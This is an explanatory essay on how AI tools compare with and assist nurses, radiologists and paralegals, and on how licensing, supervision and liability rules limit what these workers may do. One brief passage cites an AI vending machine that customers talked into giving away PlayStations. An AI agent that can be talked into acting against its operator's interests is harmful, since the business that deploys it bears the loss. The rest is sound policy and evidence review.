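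### A telephone call, a wound and a court form

A telephone triage nurse decides whether a caller needs an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment or care at home. She picks the guideline for the complaint and goes through its questions, most urgent first, until the answer to one is "yes". *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this from the notes a nurse writes during the call. An LLM picks the guideline and answers its questions, and a fixed rule turns the first "yes" into a recommendation. On 50 invented cases, the software was right in 98 per cent and a panel of five nurses in 94.4 per cent, a gap of about two cases. On a larger set of 566 cases, the same LLM without the guidelines was right in only 47 per cent.

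The company that owns the guidelines wrote the cases, building each around one guideline question, and it is a partner of the software's developers. The software also treats anything the notes don't mention as absent, so it depends on someone having asked about it. AI does worse when it has to ask the questions itself. *Guideline-as-Oracle* (2026) tested an agent that questioned simulated patients about eye complaints. The agent recognised 69 per cent of the emergencies and severely underestimated the urgency of 17 cases. Human callers also give clues that never reach the notes. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* cites interviews with Swedish nurses who lost their "clinical ear" when triage moved to text, because they could no longer hear a caller's breathing or hesitation. A triage nurse therefore seems more likely to improve on AI alone by getting the facts out of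 a caller than by applying the guideline to them.

AI alone cannot change a wound dressing, so a person using AI does better at this task than AI alone. Whether that person has to be a nurse is less clear. If software could judge from a photograph how the wound was healing and which dressing it needed, an aide might be able to follow its instructions. The nurse's training would still matter if she noticed things a photograph couldn't show, such as a smell or pain when she pressed the skin, or if the dressing took skill to apply.

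Paralegals are least protected from replacement by AI when they fill in routine court forms, because the work is nearly all text and a chatbot can ask the client for missing details. A paralegal still adds something if she notices that the client has brought the wrong form or misunderstood a question. If software catches those mistakes too, the firm may still need to pay someone, but more to take responsibility for the filing than for their expertise.

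### Why an adviser can afford mistakes

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that AI will more often be effective as a collaborator than as a replacement. A tool that replaces a worker has to be nearly flawless, because nobody is there to correct it. They give the example of an AI vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations. A tool that assists an expert can be much less reliable and still help, because the expert supplies the judgement, as a doctor does when using a stethoscope.

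An AI tool could replace staff without being flawless, because an employer compares it with the present staff, who also make mistakes and draw wages. At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, physician reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, so a tool could make many errors and still improve on that rate.

The stethoscope is also a misleading comparison. It makes a sound louder, whereas an LLM offers an opinion that the user has to accept or reject. A user who does this badly can turn right answers into wrong ones. As the tool improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Suppose a worker corrects half of the tool's wrong answers and spoils 2 per cent of its right ones:

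| Per 1,000 cases | Weaker tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool alone | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the worker corrects | 50 | 10 |
| Right answers the worker spoils | 18 | 20 |
| Errors by worker and tool together | 68 | 30 |

Leaving aside her pay, the worker reduces errors with the weaker tool but adds them with the better one. If p is the tool's error rate, c the share of errors she corrects and s the share of right answers she makes wrong, she reduces errors only when p × c is greater than (1 − p) × s. In this example, that means the tool has to be wrong in at least 3.8 per cent of cases.

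Training can raise c and lower s, so a well-trained worker stays useful for longer as tools improve. Having information that the tool lacks has the same effect. But a worker can't prevent more errors than the tool makes, and in low-stakes work, preventing all of them may soon be worth less than the cost of her time.

### Radiologists with good predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the full report of the radiology experiment that Autor cited in his 2024 essay. The researchers paid 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with an AI's estimates of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

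The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's when they saw its predictions, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that disease was absent and less accurate when it was unsure. Radiologists also took about 4 per cent longer with AI. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their errors by 4 per cent.

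Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes in how the radiologists used the AI. They gave its predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent evidence, although the AI had examined the same X-ray. The estimated rule works on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of disease:

- New log-odds = 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds + 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence

In a hypothetical case, a condition affects 10 per cent of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 40 per cent, while the AI puts it at 30. Because 30 is well above the average of 10, it looks like further evidence of disease. If the radiologist treated it as independent evidence and gave it full weight, she would raise her estimate to 72 per cent. Under the estimated rule, she would raise it to about 50. But the AI's figure probably reflects the same shadow, so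 she may have reason to lower her estimate, because the AI's is lower than hers.

The researchers then calculated who should read each X-ray if a radiologist's time cost $10 a patient and the AI cost nothing. For airspace opacity, a clouding of the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Even if a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should read only 51 per cent of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. An ideal combination of radiologists and AI would still have been somewhat more accurate than the AI alone.

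The AI was an image classifier published in 2019 that gave only a probability, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for generative AI. An LLM can give its reasons and answer questions, which might help users see where its evidence overlaps with their own. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that AI can substitute for radiologists on one diagnosis and still complement them across the whole job.

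### Doctors who left good advice unused

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) tested generative AI on harder decisions. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists rated the benefit or harm of thousands of possible actions, including the harm of leaving out important ones.

In a randomised crossover trial, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. No nurses took part. The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used the chat window sent an average of only 1.8 messages a case and often left out good recommendations GPT-5.4 gave them. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored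 higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's own.

So the physicians knew things that the AI had missed, but their actual work did not pass the test. Part of the gap may come from the marking, because an LLM graded the plans against long checklists and could count an action as missing if it was only implied. A doctor may not write down routine advice or a follow-up visit that she would arrange anyway. The cases also came with the relevant facts already assembled, so doctors could not contribute by gathering them, as they usually do.

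AI alone was also unsafe. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, mostly because the advice left something out.

### Comparisons with nurses and nurse practitioners

Google's g-AMIE interviews patients by text without giving them medical advice. It then writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, which a physician edits and approves. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, and with a group of 20 early-career doctors. All worked under the same rules, with actors playing the patients in 60 scenarios.

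| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Followed the rule against giving advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Doctor's edits failed to improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

An AI grader scored the diagnoses, but independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's highest. The nurse practitioners had no AI, so the study cannot show how well they would have done with it. Experienced doctors who supervised g-AMIE did not make its diagnoses more accurate overall. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 6.7 per cent of scenarios and worsened them in 21.7 per cent. Supervising took them about 40 per cent less time than doctors in an earlier study had spent on whole consultations by text.

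Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, who seldom interview patients by text and are not used to withholding their opinion.

Clinicians did better in a study with real patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). In it, 100 patients at a Boston practice chatted with a related Google system before an urgent appointment. Their clinicians, who could be doctors or nurse practitioners, received the transcript and then saw them, so the study comes close to comparing a clinician plus AI with AI alone. Reviewers who did not know the source of each plan found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment, but they judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. A physician watched every chat, and clinic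 staff had already excluded emergencies, so the study provides little evidence about using the system unsupervised.

AnsibleHealth, a company that monitors chronically ill patients at home, tested an AI agent on readings of blood pressure, oxygen and weight. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) report in *From Days to Minutes* that the agent caught 97.5 per cent of emergencies, while three physicians and three nurse practitioners, working individually, caught 60 per cent. The other reviewers' verdicts served as the standard. The agent could search the whole medical record, but the clinicians saw only prepared summaries, so better information may explain part of the gap. The agent also rated 22.5 per cent of readings as more urgent than the clinicians did. It cost 34 cents a reading, about what a nurse practitioner earns in 20 seconds at median American pay, so an employer might accept many false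 alarms.

How emergency department nurses compare with AI depends on the model. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave children the same urgency rating as a physician 53.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.1 per cent for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0 per cent for Grok 3. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, an LLM also outscored nurses, but only 657 of 73,236 visits were usable, and the paper advises against using the system on patients yet.

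*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a trial that randomised 2,185 outpatients. In one group, a chatbot spoke to patients and passed uncertain answers to a nurse. Nurses alone dealt with the other group. Patients were more satisfied with the combination, at 3.91 against 3.39, and had to repeat questions less often. Accuracy and safety did not differ significantly. The trial had no chatbot-only group. Reviewers later identified 40 uncertain or potentially harmful answers, including six that the software had failed to flag, which a nurse who saw only flagged answers could not have corrected.

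### Automated calls to patients

Hospitals already use AI to phone patients, which is routine nursing work. Nurses' calls set a high standard for AI to meet, because *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, a quasi-randomised trial, supports calling patients after they leave hospital.

In *Conversational AI for remote monitoring in heart failure*, software phoned 86 patients every week and completed 3,919 of 4,272 scheduled calls. Nurses reviewed the 1,962 alerts it raised, and a third led to action, usually a call from a nurse. The software saved nurses a great deal of work if they would otherwise have made all the weekly calls. If nobody would have phoned that often, it let nurses monitor patients more closely but gave them nearly 2,000 more alerts to review.

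In *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, automated calls cleared 41.4 per cent of patients after cataract surgery, while the rest still needed a clinician to ring back. In a heart disease trial, *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, only 49.5 per cent of AI call attempts got through. Patients with the system returned for check-ups more often than those without it (86.4 against 72.6 per cent), but the calls were only one part of the system.

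Cost is the strongest argument for replacing nurses on such calls. Digital Watch's *Older patients report high satisfaction with AI blood pressure support* reports that AI calls to 2,000 mostly older patients cost nearly 89 per cent less than using nurses. The software passed dangerous readings to clinicians, so the programme still took some of their time.

For now, hospitals often have a nurse check the AI's work. *Utilizing an AI-assisted virtual agent for pre-procedural patient calling* reports that registered nurses monitored the transcripts when an AI agent phoned 701 heart patients before a procedure. *Voice AI Supports Pre-Procedural Cardiac Calls* describes a similar programme in which a nurse had to sign off on every call. That programme excluded patients who needed an interpreter or a caregiver's help, though they may be the ones a nurse would help most.

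Claims about the products go further than those in the hospital studies. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports validating an AI care agent on 306,965 interactions and claims that the agent can exceed typical standards of human clinical communication. In *Evaluating a Medical-Grade Voice AI for Patient and Caregiver Guidance*, nearly 1,000 nurses played patients or caregivers in more than 20,000 conversations. Tests like these can expose dangerous answers, but they cannot show whether real patients would fare as well with the AI as with a nurse.

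### Going straight to a chatbot

Patients and clients can also use AI without a worker. Many are choosing between a chatbot and no help, so a tool that does worse than a nurse may still be worth using. Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37 per cent of the NOHARM cases, a higher share than following the advice of any of the AI systems. But doctors wrote those questions and knew which facts to include. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters, and a tenant may not mention the letter that started a deadline.

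*Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* cites a 2025 review in which LLMs judged urgency correctly in 57.8 to 76.0 per cent of self-triage tests. Urgent cases seem easier. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three chatbots recognised every emergency among 20 written cases and made their mistakes on milder ones. A chatbot that overstates urgency may send nurses more callers. In the telephone triage test, the LLM without guidelines overstated urgency in 44 per cent of cases.

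A chatbot takes work from paralegals when clients use it for something they would have paid a firm to do, such as writing a simple letter, but it takes no work from anyone when it helps people whom legal aid offices turn away. There appears to be no good trial comparing how people who rely on a chatbot do in court with how people do with no help or with a paralegal.

### Over-reliance and lost practice

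Users can trust a tool too much or too little. Kenyan clinical officers did both, accepting some harmful advice and leaving many valid alerts unresolved. Users' trust can also change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Each radiologist's monthly caseload nearly doubled and patient mortality did not change, but a small rise in missed or false diagnoses could easily fail to show up in the death rate.

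Loss of skill is a separate problem that shows only when the tool is absent. Wang and Baiocchi would measure it by comparing people who have just lost a tool with people who never had it, but no study appears to have done this over several years with nurses or paralegals. Short-term evidence from other groups is mildly encouraging. Customer-support agents kept some of the speed they had gained with AI during software outages, and law students who had used AI to gather sources later wrote better analyses without it. But both groups were learning something new, and an experienced nurse who stops practising an old skill might fare differently.

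Beginners could be at greater risk. The most efficient division of work in the radiology experiment would give the AI the clear cases and leave people many of the doubtful ones. A trainee who never reads clear cases has little chance to learn what normal looks like. Likewise, a new paralegal with little practice on ordinary forms may not notice when something is odd. Autor's argument depends on workers having enough foundational training to question the tool, and automating junior tasks could gradually eliminate such workers. A firm has little reason to prevent this, because it pays for the training and a competitor may hire the trained worker.

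Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AI can also teach. Their imagined assistant for aircraft mechanics generates realistic faults for trainees to solve, as a flight simulator does for pilots. A similar tool could give a student nurse fifty simulated deteriorating patients in a month, including rare cases she might not see in years on a ward. It could also explain her mistakes immediately, which a busy supervisor often can't. A junior paralegal who learns by filling in real forms earns fees for the firm, but practice on invented forms earns nothing, so the firm has to choose to fund it.

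## Who is allowed to do the work

AI can make nurses and paralegals more capable without extending their reach, because the law limits what they may do. A registered nurse in Texas, for example, may not make a medical diagnosis or prescribe, however accurate AI makes her. Nurse practitioners have gained some of doctors' powers, but this took decades and required a graduate degree. Some US states now give limited legal powers to people who aren't lawyers, but on a much smaller scale than nurse practitioners.

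### Supervision, liability and payment

Even when the law allows a worker to do a task, it may require supervision, and the supervisor's time then limits how much the worker can do. A lawyer who has ten hours a week for review and spends half an hour on each file can approve at most 20 files, however quickly AI helps her paralegals prepare them.

Liability also makes employers cautious. If a nurse follows wrong advice from an AI tool, a patient may sue the nurse, the hospital or both, and the hospital may decide the saving isn't worth the risk. Akber Datoo, writing in the Law Gazette, compares lawyers who use AI to a fuse, which absorbs the failure when the system is under strain but doesn't direct the current.

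Payment rules can discourage a change that the law permits. Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people, pays nurse practitioners 85 per cent of the doctor's rate for the same service. Registered nurses generally cannot bill Medicare in their own names. A clinic that moved a consultation from a doctor to a registered nurse with AI could therefore lose more in fees than it saved in wages.

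### How nurse practitioners gained doctors' powers

In the early 1960s, a group of American nurses and doctors thought that the country had too few primary care doctors and was wasting the skills of its registered nurses. They created the nurse practitioner role to address both problems. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, add that Medicare and Medicaid, the new public insurance programmes, paid for more training, and that pressure to cut costs later brought nurse practitioners into other kinds of care. The American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' main lobby, fought legal changes for nurse practitioners and still opposes giving them wider powers.

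Autor uses nurse practitioners as his main precedent and reports that their number grew from 81,000 in 2011 to about 224,000 in 2022. He warns that consistent figures are hard to find, so part of the increase may come from changes in counting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of nurse practitioner jobs at 320,400 in 2024. But in 2021, some 60 years after the occupation began, about half the states still didn't let nurse practitioners work fully independently.

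Better information technology also helped. Autor cites a 2012 study in which electronic records gave nurse practitioners more complete information about patients and improved their decisions. But the records helped people who already had substantial training, since a nurse practitioner needs a four-year nursing degree and then one to four years of graduate study. A doctor needs eight years of university and three to seven years of supervised practice as a resident. The precedent shows that people with roughly half a doctor's training can take over some of a doctor's work. Registered nurses with an associate's degree and an AI tool would start with much less training.

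The nurse practitioner role is also an imperfect precedent for improving access. Its founders wanted to relieve a shortage in primary care, but only about a third of nurse practitioners worked in that field between 2016 and 2021. Chan and Chen note anecdotal evidence that some of the pressures drawing doctors into specialties now affect nurse practitioners too.

### Nurse practitioners and doctors in emergency departments

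In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, let its nurse practitioners treat patients without a doctor's supervision. Chan and Chen used this change to compare nurse practitioners with doctors. They studied 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020, involving 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 doctors.

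A simple comparison favours the nurse practitioners only because departments gave them healthier patients. Chan and Chen therefore compared patients who came to the same department at similar times, such as the same hour and day of the week, but when different numbers of nurse practitioners were on duty. Departments set staff rotas months ahead, so patients who arrived with more nurse practitioners on duty were no sicker or healthier than the others, but they were more likely to see one.

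| | Nurse practitioners' patients | Doctors' patients | Estimated effect of seeing a nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the department | 120 minutes | 175 minutes | 11% longer |
| Cost of the visit | $813 | $978 | 7% higher |
| Preventable hospital stay within 30 days | 0.8% | 1.4% | 20% more |

The last effect is two or three extra hospital stays per 1,000 patients. The study found no clear effect on deaths within 30 days, with a range of uncertainty from 3.4 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 1.1 more.

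Nurse practitioners ordered more scans and asked specialists for advice more often than physicians did. They prescribed fewer opioids, where the greater danger is treating a patient who doesn't need them, and more antibiotics, where the greater danger is not treating a patient who does. Chan and Chen interpret this as the caution of clinicians who are less sure of the diagnosis. The gap was smaller for simpler cases and, on some measures, among more experienced clinicians. These patterns suggest where AI advice might help, but the study ended before generative AI was in use and did not test whether a tool would close the gap.

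Nurse practitioners earned about half as much as the doctors, but employing them didn't save money. Chan and Chen calculate that having nurse practitioners treat a quarter of emergency patients would cost the Veterans Health Administration $129 million a year more, even after the saving on wages. If nurse practitioners took the simplest quarter of cases, the extra cost would be about a fifth of that.

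The two professions also overlapped. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen doctor up to 38 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference between the professions. Within each profession, the annual spending gap between clinicians at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the ranking was about $900,000, three times the average gap between the professions. Employers paid doctors far more than nurse practitioners but hardly rewarded the better clinicians in either profession. A licence is thus a fairly poor guide to how well a particular person works, although it is often the best one available to patients and employers.

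### The dispute over the results

The first version of the paper quickly became part of the political argument. Fierce Healthcare's *ED docs offer better care than nurse practitioners, research finds* reported that the AMA was due to discuss it at a meeting. The AMA argues that wider powers for nurse practitioners could endanger patients and raise costs, according to *Working Paper Claims Nurse Practitioners Have Lower Productivity Than Physicians*, while supporters expect shorter waits and better access. Professional organisations objected to the findings. One representative, quoted in *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*, said the professions should focus on working together during a staffing crisis. That is reasonable advice for a hospital, but it doesn't address whether the paper's estimates are right.

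A better objection is that emergency medicine is an unusually hard test. Patients arrive with unfamiliar and sometimes dangerous conditions, while much of primary care is routine. Chan and Chen cite a 2025 study by Currie and Zhang, which found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than doctors in primary care at the same organisation. But most of them worked under supervision, so the study doesn't show how well they would do alone. Older randomised trials also found no difference between nurse practitioners and doctors, but some compared fewer than ten of each, and a review found only one trial large enough to show that their care was equivalent.

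The emergency departments always had at least one doctor on duty, so the results don't show what would happen at a rural clinic where a nurse practitioner had nobody to ask.

### What happened when states loosened the rules

Chan and Chen studied what happens when a patient sees a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor. Studies of state law measure the effects of letting nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision. Such a law may also help people who would otherwise have seen nobody, and it may change what doctors do with their time.

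Results from the states are mixed but mostly favourable. In Chan and Chen's summary, Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that people used more care after states granted nurse practitioners independence, with some signs of better quality. Alexander and Schnell (2019) found better access to mental health care and better outcomes. Stange (2014) found that a larger supply of nurse practitioners made little difference to access or prices.

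In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that stricter limits on nurse practitioners' prescribing raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3 to 16 per cent. Under stricter limits, nurse practitioners earned less and doctors earned more, as one would expect if they compete for the same work. The study found no evidence that the limits affected infant deaths or malpractice insurance premiums, although both are crude measures of check-up quality.

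These findings are compatible with Chan and Chen's. A nurse practitioner may provide slightly worse care than a doctor on average, but seeing one may still be much better for a patient than waiting two months for a doctor. Letting nurse practitioners work independently is easiest to justify where doctors are scarce and the cases are simple. An emergency department that could hire either has less reason to choose the nurse practitioner.

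### Legal licences for people who aren't lawyers

Arizona has copied the nurse practitioner model most directly. Since 2021, it has licensed legal paraprofessionals, who can represent clients in matters such as evictions, contracts, parental rights and minor crimes. Kristy Clairmont, who coordinated the training programme at the University of Arizona, told Public News Service (2022) that legal paraprofessionals, like nurse practitioners, have their own licence.

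Arizona has licensed few legal paraprofessionals. IAALS's *Assessing Arizona's Legal Paraprofessionals* counts 79 licences issued from 2021 to 2024, with 10 in the first year, 19 in the second and 25 in each of the last two. Utah licenses paralegal practitioners for family, eviction and debt cases. Washington State created a similar licence in 2012, but its Supreme Court decided in 2020 to wind the programme down, citing its cost and the small number of people interested.

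In *Outcomes of Nonlawyer Legal Practitioner Models*, Marsh reviews a 2024 survey from Arizona and reports satisfied clients, low costs and few complaints. The article appeared in a journal for paralegal educators, who would gain from more licences for nonlawyers. Clients often can't tell whether a lawyer would have got them a better result, so satisfaction and few complaints are weak evidence of quality.

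Arizona's other reform, which lets people who aren't lawyers own law firms, has attracted much more criticism. An Arizona Republic investigation, summarised in Xira's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes, and Conflicts of Interest* (2026), found consumer complaints, conflicts of interest and poor oversight. These findings shouldn't count against the paraprofessionals, because the ownership reform concerns who profits from a firm rather than who advises the client.

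### Community justice workers in Alaska

Alaska requires less training but more supervision. In 2022, its Supreme Court adopted a rule that lets community justice workers give legal help under the supervision of Alaska Legal Services Corporation, a legal aid organisation. These workers include paralegals, tribal employees and community health aides, according to ABA Journal's *Members who Inspire*, and clients must give informed consent. The workers take free online courses in one or more of five areas: food assistance, wills, child welfare cases involving Native American children, domestic violence and consumer debt. Every quarter, the organisation must report to the court on the number of clients served, case outcomes and any complaints, according to Pro Bono Institute's *Community Justice Worker Model in Alaska*.

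Burnett, Sandefur and Teufel (2025), in *Analysis of the Social and Economic Impact of the Alaska Community Justice Worker Program*, studied records from December 2021 to March 2025. Community justice workers handled more than 1,400 food assistance cases, and the client demonstrably received benefits in 73 per cent of the cases they worked on. They helped people complete 180 wills. In 2022 they took one case for every five that volunteer lawyers took, but by the end of 2024 they were taking nearly four for every one. They worked in more than half of the state's postal areas, including villages with no lawyer and no road out.

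The financial figures are less convincing. Burnett and colleagues credit the workers with recovering $23.6 million in food assistance for about 850 households. That is almost $28,000 per household, which seems high, and the brief doesn't give the period over which the benefits were counted. It also has no comparison group, so some of those families might have received the money anyway. Alaska Legal Services Corporation paid for the research.

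Alaska Legal Services Corporation's own figures also show that training people is easier than getting them to take cases. More than 200 people had completed at least one course by the time of the study, but its *2025 Year in Review* (2026) lists only 34 who handled cases in 2025. They handled 819 cases, about 24 each, while the organisation as a whole handled 4,491. It also obtained approval for five of its staff to represent people seeking protective orders against violent partners, which goes well beyond filling in forms.

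Other places are copying the idea. In Washington, D.C., the highest local court created a community justice worker programme in February 2026, and Law360's *'Community Justice' Plan Aims To Meet DC Legal Needs* reports that providers of free or low-cost legal help can apply to run it. None of these programmes appears to have published a test of justice workers using AI, and Burnett and colleagues list the role of generative AI among the open questions. The programmes would be a good place to try Autor's idea, because the workers already have permission to do the work, a narrow set of tasks and a lawyer to call.

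### Upsolve and the right to give advice

In New York, the non-profit Upsolve tried to win such permission through the courts. It wanted to train volunteers, such as the Reverend John Udo-Okon, to give free advice to people facing debt-collection lawsuits. About a quarter of the cases in the state's courts are for consumer debt, according to Shapiro and Burrus in *Amicus Brief*, and a defendant who fails to respond properly can lose by default. The state provides a simple form for responding, but volunteers who advised someone how to fill it in would have committed a crime.

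Upsolve argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the advice as speech. A federal judge agreed in 2022 and temporarily stopped the state from enforcing its ban against the programme. An appeals court set that order aside in September 2025. It accepted that the ban restricted speech but said the judge had applied too strict a test. The state only had to show that the ban served an important interest and did not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

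In March 2026, Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled for New York. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces much of his opinion. Kaplan asked whether requiring a licence protected people in general from bad advice about lawsuits, so he considered Upsolve's claim that its volunteers would give reliable and truthful advice "beside the point". He accepted that New York could have required a shorter course, but held that the choice belonged to the state.

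The ruling would be just as much of a problem for a volunteer or paralegal who used an excellent AI tool, because evidence that she gave good advice wouldn't help her. Oddly, it lets Upsolve publish its entire training guide, including when to use each defence, but doesn't let a volunteer tell one person which defence fits her case. A chatbot is open to anybody, like the guide, but tailors its answer to the user, like a volunteer. The court had no reason to decide which rule applies to it.

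The US Supreme Court declined to review the earlier appeal ruling, and the case is now back at the appeals court. Shapiro and Burrus, writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argue that New York should have to produce evidence of harm. Berry and Greenberg (2026) make a free-speech argument in *Upsolve v. James*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. The call for evidence is fair, because Kaplan decided the case without any. A trial programme could supply some, but in New York it would first need the state's permission.

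### Mazur and delegation in England

English law restricts fewer tasks. Almost anyone may give legal advice, and volunteers at the charity Citizens Advice help people with debts. But only authorised people, mainly solicitors, may "carry on the conduct of litigation", which covers formal steps such as starting a claim. For years, firms let paralegals and other unauthorised staff run cases under a solicitor's supervision.

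In September 2025, the High Court ruled in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* that paralegals and other staff who weren't solicitors could support a solicitor in litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. A paralegal who ran a case might therefore be committing a crime, however capable they or their tools were. Many firms cut back the work they gave these staff, according to New Law Journal's *Mazur appeal begins* (2026).

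The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX) appealed and won. According to the Court of Appeal's summary, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), published with the judgment on 31 March, "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while "carry on" refers to controlling them and being responsible for them. An unauthorised person may therefore do any of the tasks for a solicitor who properly supervises the work and stays responsible for it. Coupland (2026) confirms in *Mazur* that nobody will appeal further.

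The judges also said that a supervisor may need to approve some steps in advance, but that regular meetings and checks on a sample of files may be enough for routine work. A solicitor who spends 20 minutes on each file would need about 33 hours to check 100 routine files, but just over three hours to check one in ten. Sampling would therefore let paralegals who draft faster with AI finish more cases, but it would also let more errors through unless the paralegals caught them.

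The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates English solicitors, revised its guidance in June. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that solicitors must be able to show they directed each case, either through specific instructions or through a process that refers unusual problems to them. A paralegal with AI could work quite independently under such a process, as long as she recognised which problems were unusual.

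### Rules for the software itself

The *Mazur* judgment dealt with delegation to people, and lawyers soon asked whether it applied to software. Before the appeal, the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, asked the SRA for urgent advice on whether AI could make decisions that would count as conducting litigation if a person made them, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur*. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access* reports that in 2025 the SRA had already authorised Garfield, a firm whose AI assistant helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000, with services starting at £2. Garfield's founder said the technology was not conducting litigation, according to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*.

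English regulators have mostly insisted that a person stay responsible. In August, the SRA issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), after receiving 42 reports of possible misuse in a year, New Law Journal reports. It stressed that people remain responsible for their work whether or not they used AI. The barristers' regulator went further on AI agents, telling barristers to approach them with "absolute caution", according to *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns* (Taddia, 2026). These rules keep a lawyer in the process, but not necessarily a paralegal. Small debt claims are typical paralegal work, for example, but Garfield's customers pay for software to handle them.

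American states have passed several narrower laws about AI in healthcare. In 2025, Oregon barred AI and other non-human entities from using the title "nurse" and related titles. California forbade AI products to suggest that advice came from a licensed health professional when it didn't. Both laws protect patients from deception but reserve no work for nurses. A hospital may still have software phone its patients if it doesn't call the software a nurse. Illinois did reserve a task in 2025, when it banned companies from using AI to provide therapy, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work.

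Utah has moved in the opposite direction. In January 2026, it announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software could renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. A registered nurse cannot do this on her own authority. In the US Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, introduced in January 2025, would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber if the state and the federal drug regulator both approved it. Such permissions would improve patients' access but would not increase nurses' reach.

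For legal advice, US authorities have relied more on existing law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, took action against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human one. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The order restricts the company's advertising, but clients may still ask a chatbot for help.

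Unions can obtain protections that licensing law doesn't provide. After thousands of nurses went on strike at private hospitals in New York City in early 2026, the New York State Nurses Association said the nurses' new contracts included safeguards on AI. A contract can give nurses a say in choosing tools or protect them from dismissal, but it cannot let them diagnose or prescribe.

### The case for loosening licences

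Acemoglu and colleagues include looser licensing among their proposals for pro-worker AI. They expect established professions to use licences to keep out nurses and paralegals whom AI has made more capable. According to their paper, most research finds that licensing reduces competition and raises prices, with at best mixed effects on quality. They ask policymakers to watch for such exclusion but don't specify which rules to change.

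The argument is most persuasive where the realistic alternative is no help at all. A villager in Alaska with no lawyer nearby has little to lose by getting help from a supervised neighbour who knows the food assistance rules. The argument is weaker where professionals are available, as the emergency department results suggest. Prices might not fall either, because a hospital or law firm could keep what it saves on wages.

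Licensing has also saved lives. Chan and Chen cite two studies which found that fewer mothers and babies died after governments began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. Medicine was far less regulated then, so adding another year to a modern course would probably bring a much smaller benefit. A licence gives patients and clients someone to hold responsible, since a regulator can suspend a nurse or lawyer who repeatedly causes harm. A volunteer using a chatbot may have no insurance, and no licence or assets to lose.

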